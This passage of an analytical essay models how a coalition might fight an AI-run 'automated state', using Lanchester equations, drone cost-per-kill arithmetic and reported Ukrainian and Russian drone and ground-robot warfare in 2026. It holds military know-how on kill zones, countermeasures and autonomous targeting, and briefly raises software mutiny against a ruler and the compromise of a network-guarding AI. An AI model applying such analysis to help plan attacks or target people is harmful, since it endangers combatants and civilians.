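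A single aircraft type is weak evidence for a ceiling, and the calculation assumes the square law instead of testing it. The Me 262's record is also hard to attribute to air combat alone, because it arrived late, its engines wore out quickly, fuel was short, and Allied pilots attacked it on the ground and during takeoff and landing. That history supports attacking the supply system behind good aircraft more than it supports sending up three times as many planes.

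The study concludes that AI favors mass. Autonomous aircraft need no pilot training, life support or ejection seats, and a state could store them for years like missiles, testing them occasionally. An automated state could therefore build up a reserve in peacetime without keeping thousands of pilots in practice. The coalition could do the same if it is willing to lose the aircraft.

Heitzenrater and colleagues expect the fog of war to persist and perhaps thicken. They describe "fog of war machines", software that would coordinate decoys, fake radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites. They argue in part that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known method solves every case quickly. But an attacker looking for launchers needs only a good enough answer in the case at hand, so this supports their conclusion less than it might seem to. Their other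 point, that even a superintelligent AI can't analyze information it doesn't have, is harder to rebut.

If hiding does get easier, the study's case for mass weakens. The square law requires aimed fire, and forces that can't find each other have to fire into areas, where the linear law applies. An intervention might mix the two, since the defending machines can wait in hiding while advancing troops are easy to see. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* includes this mixed form, with area fire on one side and aimed fire on the other. Under its equations, an attacker needs about 1.4 times as many units if the hidden defenders spread over twice the area.

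According to the study, command will probably remain mixed, with leaders setting aims and local units choosing how to achieve them. More computing power makes little difference to this, because the front and the headquarters each have information the other lacks. A ruler who fears a mutiny by software might refuse to delegate, and an attacker could then paralyze the defense more easily by cutting its communications.

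Heitzenrater and colleagues are more optimistic about cyber defense, because AI could help programmers remove flaws before anyone uses the software. But an attacker could compromise the AI that guards a network.

### Replacement and the factories

Lanchester's basic equations describe two forces that receive no reinforcements, as *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) notes. Analysts have long modified them. *Simplified Model of a Symmetric Tactical Air War* (Giamboni, Mengel and Dishington, 1951) used a version that described the growth and decay of two air forces.

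For an automated defense, the simplest change is to add factory output. Suppose the coalition has the 300 superior aircraft and the defender has 850 cheap drones. One aircraft destroys nine drones every 100 days, and one drone destroys one aircraft every 100 days. If factories deliver P drones a day, then

change in drones per day = P − 0.09 × aircraft

aircraft lost per day = 0.01 × drones

If the defender produces P drones a day, the coalition needs P / 0.09 aircraft just to destroy them as they arrive, or about 11 for each drone produced per day. Only the remaining aircraft reduce the existing stock of drones, and the square law applies to them as before.

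| Drones produced per day | Coalition aircraft tied up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Coalition wins with 99 aircraft left |
| 1 | 11 | Coalition wins with 67 aircraft left |
| 2 | 22 | Defender wins with 180 drones left |
| 10 | 111 | Defender wins with 716 drones left |

Without production, the battle lasts about two months. Adding only two drones a day to a stock of 850 is enough to change which side wins. At 27 a day, all 300 aircraft could at best destroy drones as fast as the factories build them.

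Attacking the factories looks much better in this model. Suppose the defender makes ten drones a day, and the coalition loses ten of its 300 aircraft in an opening raid that stops production completely. The other 290 then win with about 62 left. A real raid is unlikely to stop all production, since the defender can bury, scatter and repair its factories. But if the coalition won only at the front, it would still have to keep enough aircraft there to destroy each day's output for as long as the factories ran.

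The coalition can also replace its losses. In this example, one superior aircraft a day offsets three cheap drones a day, and the coalition's factories may be out of the defender's reach. The difficulty is building the better aircraft quickly enough. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defense publication, manufacturing lead times are growing for the most advanced systems, such as the F-35 fighter.

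Some of the machines also have to support the ones that fight. MacKay considers a force in which effectiveness rises in proportion to the number of support units behind each fighting unit. Such a force is strongest when half its units are in support. A state with 10,000 robots might therefore do best with 5,000 of them carrying ammunition, charging batteries and making repairs. An attacker who counted all 10,000 as fighters would badly overestimate the force's strength.

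### What each kill costs

A one-way attack drone fits Lanchester's equations badly because it destroys itself when it hits. It is closer to ammunition than to an aircraft, and cost per kill is a more useful measure.

EurAsian Times puts the price of an interceptor for the American Patriot air defense system at about $4 million and contrasts these interceptors with the mass-produced Shahed drones they often shoot down. If a drone costs $40,000, which is within the usual range of estimates for the Shahed, and an interceptor works 70% of the time, the defender spends about $5.7 million per drone destroyed, or 143 times the drone's price. Firing two interceptors at each drone raises the chance of a kill to 91% and the cost per kill to $8.8 million. An interceptor that cost the same as the drone and also worked 70% of the time would reduce the ratio to 1.4.

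Firing can be worthwhile for the defender even at a bad cost ratio. A $4 million missile is cheap if it stops a drone from destroying a $100 million radar. The ratio matters when the attacks continue, because the defender runs short of money or, more likely, missiles. Both sides in an intervention could exploit this.

Price also affects which aircraft to buy. RAND estimates, according to ScienceBlog, that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie, so a state could buy 4.7 times as many of the robotic fighters for the same money. To be worth its price, the J-20 would have to be about 22 times as effective under the square law, but only 4.7 times as effective under the linear law. If it were nine times as effective, it would therefore be worth buying only under the linear law.

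A coalition can also combine the two kinds. MacKay shows that a mixed force's strength is its average effectiveness times the square of its total number. Adding 300 cheap drones to the 300 superior aircraft lowers average effectiveness from nine to five but raises total strength from 810,000 to 1.8 million, about twice that of the 950. The drones help mostly by drawing fire away from the superior aircraft, so the gain shrinks if the enemy can tell them apart.

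The US armed forces are moving toward such a mixture. *From Slogan to Standard* (Benitez, 2026) reports that the Air Force, Army and Navy are trying to supplement their few expensive weapons with many cheaper ones, and that the Pentagon has requested $54 billion to expand autonomous drone warfare.

### What the models leave out

Lanchester's equations leave out terrain and distance, which matter as much for machines as for soldiers. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulates two moving swarms and finds a critical weapon range. If the defenders' weapons have a shorter range than this, the attacking swarm behaves as if it were 10 to 100 times larger. Adding defenders is a poor way to offset this, although the square law implies otherwise.

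Simple errors can make even models built for drones underestimate how many defenders are needed. In *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (2026), defending drones can drive attackers off course by where they fly. An early version let destroyed defenders keep doing this, so fewer than 50 defenders seemed enough to stop 50 attackers with longer-range weapons. Removing the effect of destroyed drones raised the requirement to 52 or 65, depending on the method.

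The equations also leave out surprise, because they start with both sides ready and shooting. If an attack destroys 100 of the 950 drones while they are still in their sheds, the 300 win instead of losing.

The equations also keep each side's effectiveness fixed, although *The planar Lanchester model of insurgent warfare* (2025) notes that it can be allowed to vary over time. Adaptation probably matters more without soldiers, since one software update can improve every drone at once. In the battle against 850 drones, the 300 aircraft lose if their advantage falls from nine to eight.

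Of the factors Lanchester's equations omit, morale matters least for the automated side, because its machines might well fight to the finish, as the equations assume. Morale and political support still matter for the coalition, which beats 850 drones only if it accepts the loss of 201 of its 300 aircraft. If its governments called off the attack after losing 90, the coalition would abandon a battle the equations predict it would win, leaving the defender with about 556 drones.

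## Observation: attacking across ground covered by drones in Ukraine

Lanchester's equations assume that two forces are already shooting at each other. In Ukraine, getting close enough to shoot is often the hardest part of an attack, because the attackers first have to cross the kill zone. Neither army is automated, since both use soldiers and remotely piloted drones, and both attack and defend. Still, this war offers more evidence than any other about people attacking through large numbers of drones.

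### How the kill zone works

A strike begins when something detects a soldier or a vehicle. It is usually a camera on a reconnaissance drone, but it can also be a microphone, a satellite, an intercepted radio signal or another soldier. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre, reports that drones supply 86% of the targeting data that Ukrainian commanders receive.

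The sighting then goes onto a shared map, which in Ukraine is part of the Delta software. *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) traces Delta to work that volunteers and military technologists began in 2014. Its use grew rapidly after the full-scale invasion in 2022, helped by broadband internet in even the most remote parts of the front. Because everyone works from the same map, one unit can find a target and another can attack it. The shared map also means that a cheap drone is often good enough, because it only has to fly to a place that other sensors have already found.

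An officer at a command post then chooses a weapon, which may be artillery, a heavy drone that drops bombs, or a first-person-view drone, whose pilot can aim for a tank's hatch or chase a soldier on foot. Zagorodnyuk puts the time from sighting to strike at minutes, sometimes seconds.

After a strike, someone has to check whether it worked. Briefly's *How Ukraine Turned the Tables on Russia* describes a drone dropping a bomb between two Russian soldiers on a dirt road. Both got up and staggered into the trees. The Ukrainian commander was watching on a screen about ten miles behind the front and knew which trees they were in. A soldier who survives a stray shell can usually get away, but the commander was still watching these two and could try again. Drones can therefore miss quite often without the ground becoming much safer to cross.

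### How deep it is and how many people it kills

The kill zone has no fixed edge. A Ukrainian participant told Molloy that an off-the-shelf Mavic camera drone can fly 3 kilometers, or 15 kilometers out and 15 back with modified antennas, signal boosters, some luck and no jamming. Short-range strike drones reach a few dozen kilometers, according to RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore.

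Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn, in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*, describe Ukrainian mid-range drone strikes 30 to 100 kilometers behind the front as an expansion of the kill zone. The targets that far back are mostly trucks, depots and radars, so the danger to a single soldier is lower. But an attacking army has to bring its fuel and ammunition through this area before its infantry can start crossing the kill zone nearer the front.

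Drones cause close to 80% of casualties, by most estimates. Horowitz and colleagues estimate 75 to 85% in the frontline kill zone. Molloy attributes to drones about 80% of battlefield casualties and 60 to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damages or destroys. Zagorodnyuk attributes over 80% of enemy casualties to Ukraine's drone units, which have 20% of the force's personnel.

These estimates probably go back to the same Ukrainian military reports, so they are less independent than they look, and they don't all count the same thing. Molloy interviewed 38 people, including Ukrainian soldiers, drone makers and Australian officials, which is a good way to learn how drones work but can't establish which weapon caused each death. Drones film their own strikes, while a mine may kill someone at night without anyone seeing it, so the counts could overstate the drones' share.

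Even if the 80% figure is accurate, mines and artillery would have hit some of the soldiers hit by drones if there had been no drones. Ukraine has relied on drones partly because it has at times been short of artillery shells, so the share also reflects how much other ammunition it had.

### What happened to massed attacks

Russia invaded in 2022 with long columns of armored vehicles. According to Zagorodnyuk, an army that tries to gather a large force near the front today usually takes losses before it meets enemy ground troops, because drones can find and strike the force faster than it can assemble.

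Russian commanders have therefore largely replaced big assaults with infiltration. A handful of soldiers spread out, hide where they can and move forward a little at a time between Ukrainian positions. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the attacker gets through by concentrating its force at one point at one time. Infiltrators gather at one point gradually, in groups small enough that each may escape notice. The attack succeeds if enough of them survive to hold the place where they meet.

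Infiltration takes a lot of soldiers. Konstantin Mashovets, a retired Ukrainian colonel, says Russia advances only where it can keep up a nearly continuous flow of infiltrators. He adds that the method has begun to work less well because Ukraine has become better at finding them and Russia has fewer soldiers to send. His comments come from an Al Jazeera report reprinted by Grenada Chronicle as *Russia lost 68,000 soldiers in November to gain 20sq km of Ukraine* (2026).

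Ukrainian attackers face the same danger. Terajima (2026), in *Inside Ukraine's secret counteroffensive in heavily fortified Donbas*, interviewed a soldier who had crossed a mined field and then a river within reach of Russian artillery. A swarm of first-person-view drones then began hunting him, and he was convinced they would kill him. Mines and rivers also help stop attacks here by slowing people down, which gives the drones more time to find them.

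The human cost of taking ground has become enormous. In this table, the casualties are Ukraine's count of Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded.

| Month in 2026 | Net change in ground held by Russia | Russian casualties |
|---|---|---|
| April | 141 sq km gained | 35,203 |
| October | 27 sq km lost | 54,400 |
| November | Under 20 sq km gained | 68,104 |

The April figures come from the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia*, which cites the Ukrainian monitoring group DeepState for the change in territory. The October and November changes come from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank that maps the front every day. Critical Threats' *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 1, 2026* contains ISW's October assessment.

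Ukraine has an interest in reporting high Russian losses, and Al Jazeera could not verify its count. EconoTimes' *Ukraine Estimates Record 68,104 Russian Personnel Losses in November* (2026) adds that the bulletins don't show how many of the soldiers counted died.

The table implies about 250 casualties per square kilometer gained in April and at least 3,400 in November. The November ratio exaggerates the change because it divides by a net gain close to zero. Russian troops entered about 232 square kilometers that month, including places they infiltrated without controlling, and Ukrainian forces liberated or cleared about 214. Dividing by the 232 instead gives about 290 casualties per square kilometer entered. Casualties per square kilometer entered may not have risen much since April, but Russia can no longer keep most of the ground its troops enter.

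According to ISW, Russia now recruits fewer soldiers than it loses but has kept attacking. An intervening coalition whose governments could be voted out would probably stop far sooner.

### Zagorodnyuk's argument that drones favor defense

Western armies usually plan to win control of the air first. Their aircraft then destroy enemy formations and keep enemy aircraft away, so ground forces can gather and move. Zagorodnyuk argues that this plan treats the air as a single space, which was a fair assumption when the main threats were aircraft and the missiles that shoot them down.

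In Ukraine, reconnaissance drones fly high, long-range strike drones fly at medium altitude, and dense swarms of small drones fly tens or hundreds of meters above the ground. Each layer needs its own sensors and weapons. A fighter pilot can drive every enemy aircraft from the sky and still do very little to stop a small drone that takes off from behind a barn. Zagorodnyuk calls this kind of air control "band-limited", meaning that it holds at some altitudes and for some periods but no longer makes the sky safe for the troops below.

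This, combined with constant surveillance and cheap precise weapons, makes large ground movements easy to see and strike. Zagorodnyuk concludes that drones currently favor defense, whereas earlier revolutions in military technology generally favored attack. He doesn't expect this balance to be permanent.

The war in Ukraine supports the claim about low-flying drones better than the claim about air superiority. Russia failed to destroy Ukraine's air defenses in 2022, and Ukraine never had the aircraft to try to destroy Russia's, so neither army has attacked through a belt of drones with full control of the upper air. Zagorodnyuk also cites Iran's drone attacks on American forces and their allies in the Middle East. Those attacks hit bases and infrastructure, and defending those is a different problem from protecting troops on the move.

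Control of the upper air could still help troops indirectly. Aircraft that can fly freely over the enemy's rear can bomb drone workshops, command posts, roads and the buildings where crews shelter. These strikes won't stop drones already in flight, but they may leave the enemy with fewer to launch later. The size of that reduction is a guess, and an intervention by a coalition with a strong air force would depend heavily on it.

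### How Ukraine took ground back

Ukraine attacked successfully in 2026, which neither side should have been able to do if drones simply favored defense. As late as December 2025, Kirichenko judged Russia to be ahead in the drone war (*Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war*, 2025). In February 2026, Ukraine retook 78 square miles (about 200 square kilometers) in five days, which Horowitz and colleagues attribute largely to the growth of its drone operations.

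Ukraine reportedly made further gains throughout the spring. These were local, since Russia still gained ground overall in April. In May, however, Russia had its first net monthly loss of territory in years, according to RSIS.

One cause was Russia's loss of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. Russian units had been using it to steer drones live beyond the range of ordinary radio links. In February, Ukraine managed to restrict this use, and the Kyiv Independent describes Russia as effectively cut off. Rob Lee, an expert on the Russian military at the Foreign Policy Research Institute, considers the loss a game changer because Starlink is fast, fairly cheap and almost impossible to jam, and Russia has nothing comparable.

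Ukraine depends on American satellites too. Psaropoulos (2026), in *Russia lost 68,000 troops in November to seize 20 sq km*, reports that restrictions on Starshield, the government version of Starlink, are hampering Ukraine's air defense. A coalition that includes the United States would face less risk of such restrictions. An automated state that expected a war would presumably avoid relying on a foreign company's satellites.

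Ukraine also greatly increased its mid-range strikes on the fuel and ammunition depots, command posts, trucks, radars, jammers and air defenses that sustain a front. One drone used in these strikes, the American-designed Hornet, costs roughly $5,000, carries a 5-kilogram warhead up to 200 kilometers and can partly guide itself to a target. The Ukrainian FP-2 carries 107 kilograms, enough to destroy or at least disable any Russian armored vehicle.

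Strikes on radars and jammers make later strikes easier. Kyle Glen, an investigator at the Centre for Information Resilience, told the Kyiv Independent that Ukraine had targeted nearly 80 Russian air defense and electronic warfare systems in March and April. Each loss lets more drones through, and Glen warned of a "cascading failure". According to the Atlantic Council, Russia faces hard choices about where to place its limited air defenses because Ukraine is also bombing targets inside Russia.

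The strikes on supplies have pushed Russian depots back. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator, told the Kyiv Independent that Russia used to keep supplies and command posts 60 to 80 kilometers from the front and now keeps them 100 to 120 kilometers away or farther. Longer trips give drones more time to hit the trucks. RSIS cites analysts who assessed 130 strikes on logistics vehicles in May. Ukrainian drones also dropped mines on highways.

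Some of Russia's difficulties had little to do with Ukrainian weapons. Putiata says a plan to recruit students as drone pilots reached 16% of its target in four months. Russia lowered the entry standards for Rubicon, its best drone unit, in order to expand it. A new central force also took drone teams from many combat brigades. The price of a 50-kilometer spool of fiber-optic cable, which many Russian drones need, rose from about $300 to about $2,500. An automated state could also run short of cable or chips, but it would not need to recruit drone pilots.

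All of this happened within a few months, so it is hard to say how much each cause contributed. RSIS mainly credits mid-range strikes because Russian advances slowed as the strikes increased. But Russia also lost Starlink and began to run short of soldiers at about the same time, so the timing is weak evidence for any single explanation.

### Operation Vivaldi

The best-documented breakthrough came near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, in an offensive the Ukrainian army named Operation Vivaldi. Axe (2026), in *Russia spent 18 months building the road to Sloviansk*, dates the first attack to May 22 and notes that nobody outside the army reported it until late August.

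By late September, Ukrainian armored vehicles were reaching heavy Russian fortifications without coming under drone attack, which ISW took as a sign that Ukraine had gained the upper hand in drones there (Zoria, 2026, *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia's drones out of the fight*). In October, a Ukrainian drone officer said troops had encircled and retaken the village of Kolodiazi without street fighting while drones "closed" the sky (Zoria, 2026, *Ukraine retook Kolodiazi north of Lyman*).

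Revishvili concludes in *Operation Vivaldi* (2026) that maneuver is still possible with careful planning, secrecy and tactical ingenuity. This is close to Biddle's view that skill matters more than equipment. ISW puts more weight on the fight between the two sides' drones, which Ukraine had apparently won before the armor moved. The two explanations are compatible, since planning an attack now includes planning how to remove the defender's drones. On either account, the kill zone stops attackers only while the defender can keep drones over it.

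Ukraine says it retook 277 square kilometers and hit 8,000 Russian troops in the operation, according to Stanovych (2026) in *Ukraine blocks Russia from outflanking its fortress cities in Donbas*. Outsiders have confirmed only some of Ukraine's claims. Meduza's *Ukraine’s ‘Operation Vivaldi’ pushed Russian forces back around Lyman in the Donbas* (2026) found that published footage showed Russia's position had worsened, but in mid-September Meduza could not confirm the commander's claim that Ukraine had driven Russian forces back across the Chornyi Zherebets River.

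The advance was also slow, averaging about two square kilometers a day. It covered 277 square kilometers between May 22 and October 14, when the operation was announced to be complete. Coalition troops might move faster with air support, but that pace should discourage anyone planning to occupy a whole country.

### The front at the end of 2026

In October, Russia lost more ground than it took for the second month in a row. NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026) reports ISW's assessment that Russia had lost the initiative across much of the front and kept it only near the town of Dobropillia, while Ukraine held it around Kupiansk, Lyman and Oleksandrivka. Even near Dobropillia, Russia was launching about 30 assaults a day for small gains that it could not turn into lasting control.

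Neither side gained much ground in November, and mapmakers disagree about which side made a net gain. ISW found a small net Russian gain. Костенко (2026), in *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*, reports that the Black Bird Group, which also tracks the war, found that the area under Russian control shrank by 88 square kilometers. Such disagreements are normal where each side may have only a few hidden soldiers in a village.

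Russia's autumn offensive in the Donbas has very likely run out of strength, according to *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn* (Jomini of the West, 2026). But Ukraine took no territory in the last week of November, according to the same analysis, and its own operations have probably paused. The ground had begun to freeze, which makes it easier for vehicles to drive off-road.

Russia is still ahead over the whole year. Ukraine's army chief puts Russia's gains in 2026 at about 1,700 square kilometers, or about 0.3% of Ukraine, while Russia claims 6,500 (Vivdych 2026, *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026*). The front therefore still moves despite the drones, and the advantage has shifted between the sides within a few months, but neither side has turned a local success into a rapid advance.

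### What works against drones, with and without operators

Both armies have found ways to protect themselves from drones, but many work only against drones with a pilot or a control link.

| Countermeasure | How it works in Ukraine | If the drones have no operator or link |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming the control signal | The pilot loses the drone | No effect |
| Intercepting the video feed | Soldiers see where the drone is heading | There may be no feed to intercept |
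| Cutting satellite internet | Pilots lose live control at long range | No effect on a drone that flies itself |
| Killing drone crews | The enemy loses scarce, trained people | There are no crews |
| Nets over roads | Drones get caught before they reach vehicles | Still works |
| Night, bad weather and trees | Cameras and pilots miss people and trucks | Works if the sensors are poor enough |
| Interceptor drones and guns | They destroy the drone in the air | Still works |
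| Strikes on depots, radars and jammers | Fewer drones fly, and fewer defenses stop the attacker's own | Still works |

Jamming was becoming less effective even before drones had much autonomy. According to Molloy, in 2023 most first-person-view drones used two radio bands, around 868 and 915 megahertz. They later spread across about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, and neither army has enough jammers to cover that range along the whole front. Drones that trail a fiber-optic cable have no radio control signal to jam. Some drones also carry Ukrainian SIM cards and connect through the ordinary mobile phone network.

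Once a pilot has selected a target, Ukraine's TFL-1 guidance system can finish the attack autonomously if the control link fails. RSIS calls drones with such guidance immune to jamming. That is true of the control link, but a drone that relies on satellite navigation to reach the area can still get lost if someone jams the navigation signal.

An automated defense would also need links to send a truck's location from the sensor that spots it to a drone somewhere else, even though drones without pilots don't have to send video to a person. Without a shared picture like Delta's, each drone would have to find its own targets, which takes more battery power and a better camera. An attacker who cut those links might leave thousands of drones searching separately, without coordination, but wouldn't stop them. The defender could reduce the damage by burying cables and letting nearby machines relay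 messages to one another.

Interceptor drones are probably the most useful countermeasure that would still work against fully autonomous drones, because they don't depend on how the target is steered. The Kyiv Independent puts the price of Ukraine's Sting interceptor at about $2,300, compared with at least $35,000 for a basic Shahed-type drone. Interceptors have also brought down thousands of Russian reconnaissance drones near the front. This disrupts the first step in operating a kill zone, which is finding targets for the strike drones.

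The Sting has no price advantage against the cheapest drones. A typical radio-controlled first-person-view drone can cost as little as $350, and destroying one with a Sting costs more than six times that. An attacker would do better to save its interceptors for reconnaissance drones and use nets, guns or armor against the rest.

Nets are cheap, but people have to put them up and mend them. Both armies' drones have flown in through holes and open ends to attack vehicles underneath. RSIS doubts that Russia can afford to cover every supply road now that drones reach so far behind the front. An advancing coalition would also have to build its nets in territory it had just taken, with the defender's drones overhead.

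Ukraine increasingly attacks and resupplies at night, in poor weather or under trees, when Russian drones are least able to make out people and vehicles. Against an automated defense, how well this worked would depend largely on whether the defender had trained its software to recognize them in these conditions. Ukrainian crews needed time to learn to spot Russian infiltrators, and a coalition could try to finish its attack before the defender's software learned to spot its soldiers.

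## Observation: how much of a war effort machines already do

Ukraine probably relies on machines more than any other country at war, but people still do most of the work. Its ground robots carry supplies and occasionally fight, but they almost never choose what to attack. People steer, load, repair and build them. Some jobs are much further from full automation than others.

### Supplies and the wounded

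Robots have gone furthest in delivering supplies. Ukraine's ground robots completed 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026. Defense Ministry data in Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026) show 14,059 in May and 25,143 in August. Farrell's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports 31,398 in October. In November, the robots completed about one mission every 80 seconds. *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*, from the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, puts that month's count at 31,769 and the total for the year to that point at 203,019.

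Growth slowed from 26% in August to 1% in November. Mud, too few operators, too few robots or chance could each explain the slowdown.

Units have a reason to log every mission because they earn "e-points" for each one, which they can exchange for equipment. Specialists at Brave1, the government's defense technology cluster, verify the records, but some of the growth may still come from better record-keeping. The log covers only successful missions, so it can't show how often robots fail.

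*Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes how Ukraine uses ground robots to move supplies. Large trucks bring ammunition, water, food, batteries and building materials to distribution points in the rear. The loads then move to pickups, then to all-terrain vehicles or motorcycles, and finally to soldiers on foot. Robots take over the last stages, inside the kill zone.

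The 3rd Assault Brigade, one of the heaviest users, increased its robotic deliveries from 30 tons in January 2025 to 300 tons in January 2026. That is about ten tons a day, or roughly one heavy truckload. The brigade reports that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. In the 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment, robots handle up to 90% of deliveries. Both units are enthusiastic adopters, and the percentages cover only the stretch nearest the front. People still drive the trains and trucks that bring the cargo across the country.

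The robots are slow. Near Pokrovsk in March, a Bizon robot took 12 hours to fetch a wounded soldier from 12 kilometers away, averaging two kilometers an hour over the round trip. A first-person-view drone hit the robot on the way, and its operators briefly lost contact with it, but the soldier survived. An army can keep sending robots after losing several, which it would hardly do with human rescue teams. Bidochko also describes a soldier trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots that went to get him, and the seventh brought him out.

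### How many robots this uses up

Russian drones and mines now destroy the robots after fewer missions. A commander in the Khartiia unit says robots near Kupiansk last three or four missions, down from 12 to 15 (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*). November's deliveries would have used up 2,100 to 2,600 robots if robots everywhere still lasted 12 to 15 missions, or about 8,000 to 10,600 if they lasted three or four. The real figure is probably in between, because Kupiansk is one of the harder sectors.

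Both estimates are large compared with the fleet. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) put it at several thousand robots in September, so Ukraine must be replacing much of it every month or two. At $10,000 per robot, a delivery costs about $750 in robots if each one lasts 13 missions, and about $2,900 if it lasts three and a half. Most armies would readily pay that to spare a soldier the trip. But the deliveries still cause losses, which are now robots that factories must replace instead of infantry.

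Russia also uses ground robots, and Ukraine attacks them with drones. *More than 3,000 Russian UGVs struck by drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) lists 215 hits in March and 511 in August. The increase could mean that Ukraine got better at finding the robots or that Russia sent more of them. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the year's total had passed 4,000 by late November, while the General Staff's separate tally since 2022 stood at 3,213. The two totals can't both be right if they count the same thing. The larger one may include robots that Russia recovered and repaired, or robots hit more than once.

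Ukraine says these losses force Russia to use troops and armored vehicles for supply runs again. Russia can use people when it runs out of robots, but a fully automated defense could do so only by conscripting civilians.

### Robots in combat

Combat makes up only 2% of the 3rd Assault Brigade's ground robot tasks, according to Bidochko, but there are now enough cases to compare.

In the best-known defensive case, a single Droid TW 12.7, a tracked robot with a heavy machine gun, held an intersection against repeated Russian assaults for 45 days in the summer of 2025. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) puts its price at $10,000 to $30,000. A person operated the robot remotely, while drones overhead constantly watched for approaching soldiers and passed on their positions. Someone also had to bring it ammunition and charge its batteries.

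Attacks by robots alone are newer. In April, President Volodymyr Zelensky announced that ground robots and drones had taken a Russian position without infantry and that the Russians there had surrendered. He didn't give the position's location or size. In The Moscow Times' *Zelensky Says Kyiv Seized a Russian Position With Drones and Robots* (2026), the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Stupak guesses that the position was small and secondary but thinks its capture may point to a significant shift. Later in the year, operators used three aerial drones and two armed ground robots to kill a five-man Russian infiltration squad north of Dobropillia, according to Noone. In July, an uncrewed boat landed a machine-gun robot on the Russian-held Kinburn Spit, but the outcome is unclear.

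The largest robot assault so far, reported in early November, took place near Lyman. Defense Express' *Russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, citing Russian Telegram channels, says the assault used 28 robots and no Ukrainian infantry. Two robots carried automatic grenade launchers, 18 carried two anti-tank launchers each, and eight carried explosives to set off inside Russian positions.

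The attack failed. 24 Канал's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* reports that Russian sources say they stopped it with many first-person-view drones and air-dropped bombs. The subtitle of Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026) says the Russian drones won, but "the next 28 might get through". They may, but a tracked robot crossing open ground is as easy to see as a person, is usually slower, and can't dive into a ditch for cover.

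Robots did better during Operation Vivaldi in the same area, after Ukraine cleared away many Russian drones. Some carried two grenade launchers each, fired at Russian positions and then exploded inside the shelters (Mukhina 2026, *New Vivaldi tactic*). Soldiers still had to ride in afterward and hold the ground, according to *Armored assaults aren't dead* (Axe 2026).

Russia has claimed a robot assault of its own, in the Zaporizhzhia region. In the Kremlin's account, as Axe retells it, one robot blew itself up, a second fired a grenade launcher at the Ukrainian positions, and a third laid mines to guard against a counterattack. The Kremlin's account is the only evidence for the result.

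One intersection and one failed assault are limited evidence, but they fit the theory that defenders have the advantage, since an attacking robot has to cross craters and mud under fire. An automated state could therefore have a strong defense long before its robots could retake ground effectively. A coalition that seized an airfield or a port might face a weaker ground counterattack than it expected, though it would still face drone attacks.

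### Navigation, guidance and the choice of targets

People use "autonomous" for at least three different abilities, and armies have made very uneven progress with them.

Navigation is hard for ground robots. According to Noone, even the latest machine vision has trouble with the churned-up earth between the armies. The Ukrainian government's article on its robot missions includes a November photograph of soldiers helping a robot that had driven onto sand beside a road. Tencore, a Ukrainian manufacturer, says its AI drove robots on a 17-hour front-line route with the Achilles brigade and calls this a world first. Katola (2026), in *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*, points out that in an interview published on November 11 the company had called an earlier mission only "maybe" the first and had not named a unit.

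There are far fewer obstacles in the air than on the ground. Russia has drones and cruise missiles that can navigate without satellites, so jamming satellite signals doesn't send them off course.

Terminal guidance systems such as Ukraine's TFL-1 steer a drone through the last part of its flight after a pilot has picked the target. According to CSIS figures from April, summarized by the AI news site The Decoder, autonomous navigation raises the hit rate of first-person-view drones from 10–20% to 70–80%. This reduces the number of drones needed for each hit from between five and ten to fewer than two. Better software could therefore increase hits as much as a severalfold rise in drone production. The figures may somewhat overstate the software's effect if the best crews got it first.

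Automating target selection would remove the human. Software can already do much of the searching for targets. Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (roughly, "Found it, hit it, and no operator"), quotes a Ukrainian user who says the AI marks targets from a kilometer away that the user may not have seen at all. As of April, CSIS found that humans still made all the attack decisions.

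Some weapons probably no longer need a person to choose their targets. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russia struck Kyiv on December 2 with autonomously guided drones, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The drones that struck Kyiv did not necessarily choose their own targets, since they could have flown to fixed coordinates and used their cameras only to hit the right part of a building. Kryzhanivska also cites the Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin, who counts 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight within 48 hours. Luzghin thinks Russia is using the city to calibrate its guidance software and checking the results in videos that residents post online.

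Ukraine recently used an AI-powered interceptor from Perennial Autonomy to shoot down a Geran-5, a Russian jet-powered attack drone. Machines will probably be allowed to select their own targets in air defense sooner than on the ground, because there is little time to get a person's approval and drones over a battlefield are seldom civilian.

Software can also identify a power station much more easily than a tank under a tree, and a tank more easily than it can tell a soldier from a farmer. An automated state that accepted civilian deaths could skip that last distinction, which is the hardest to make.

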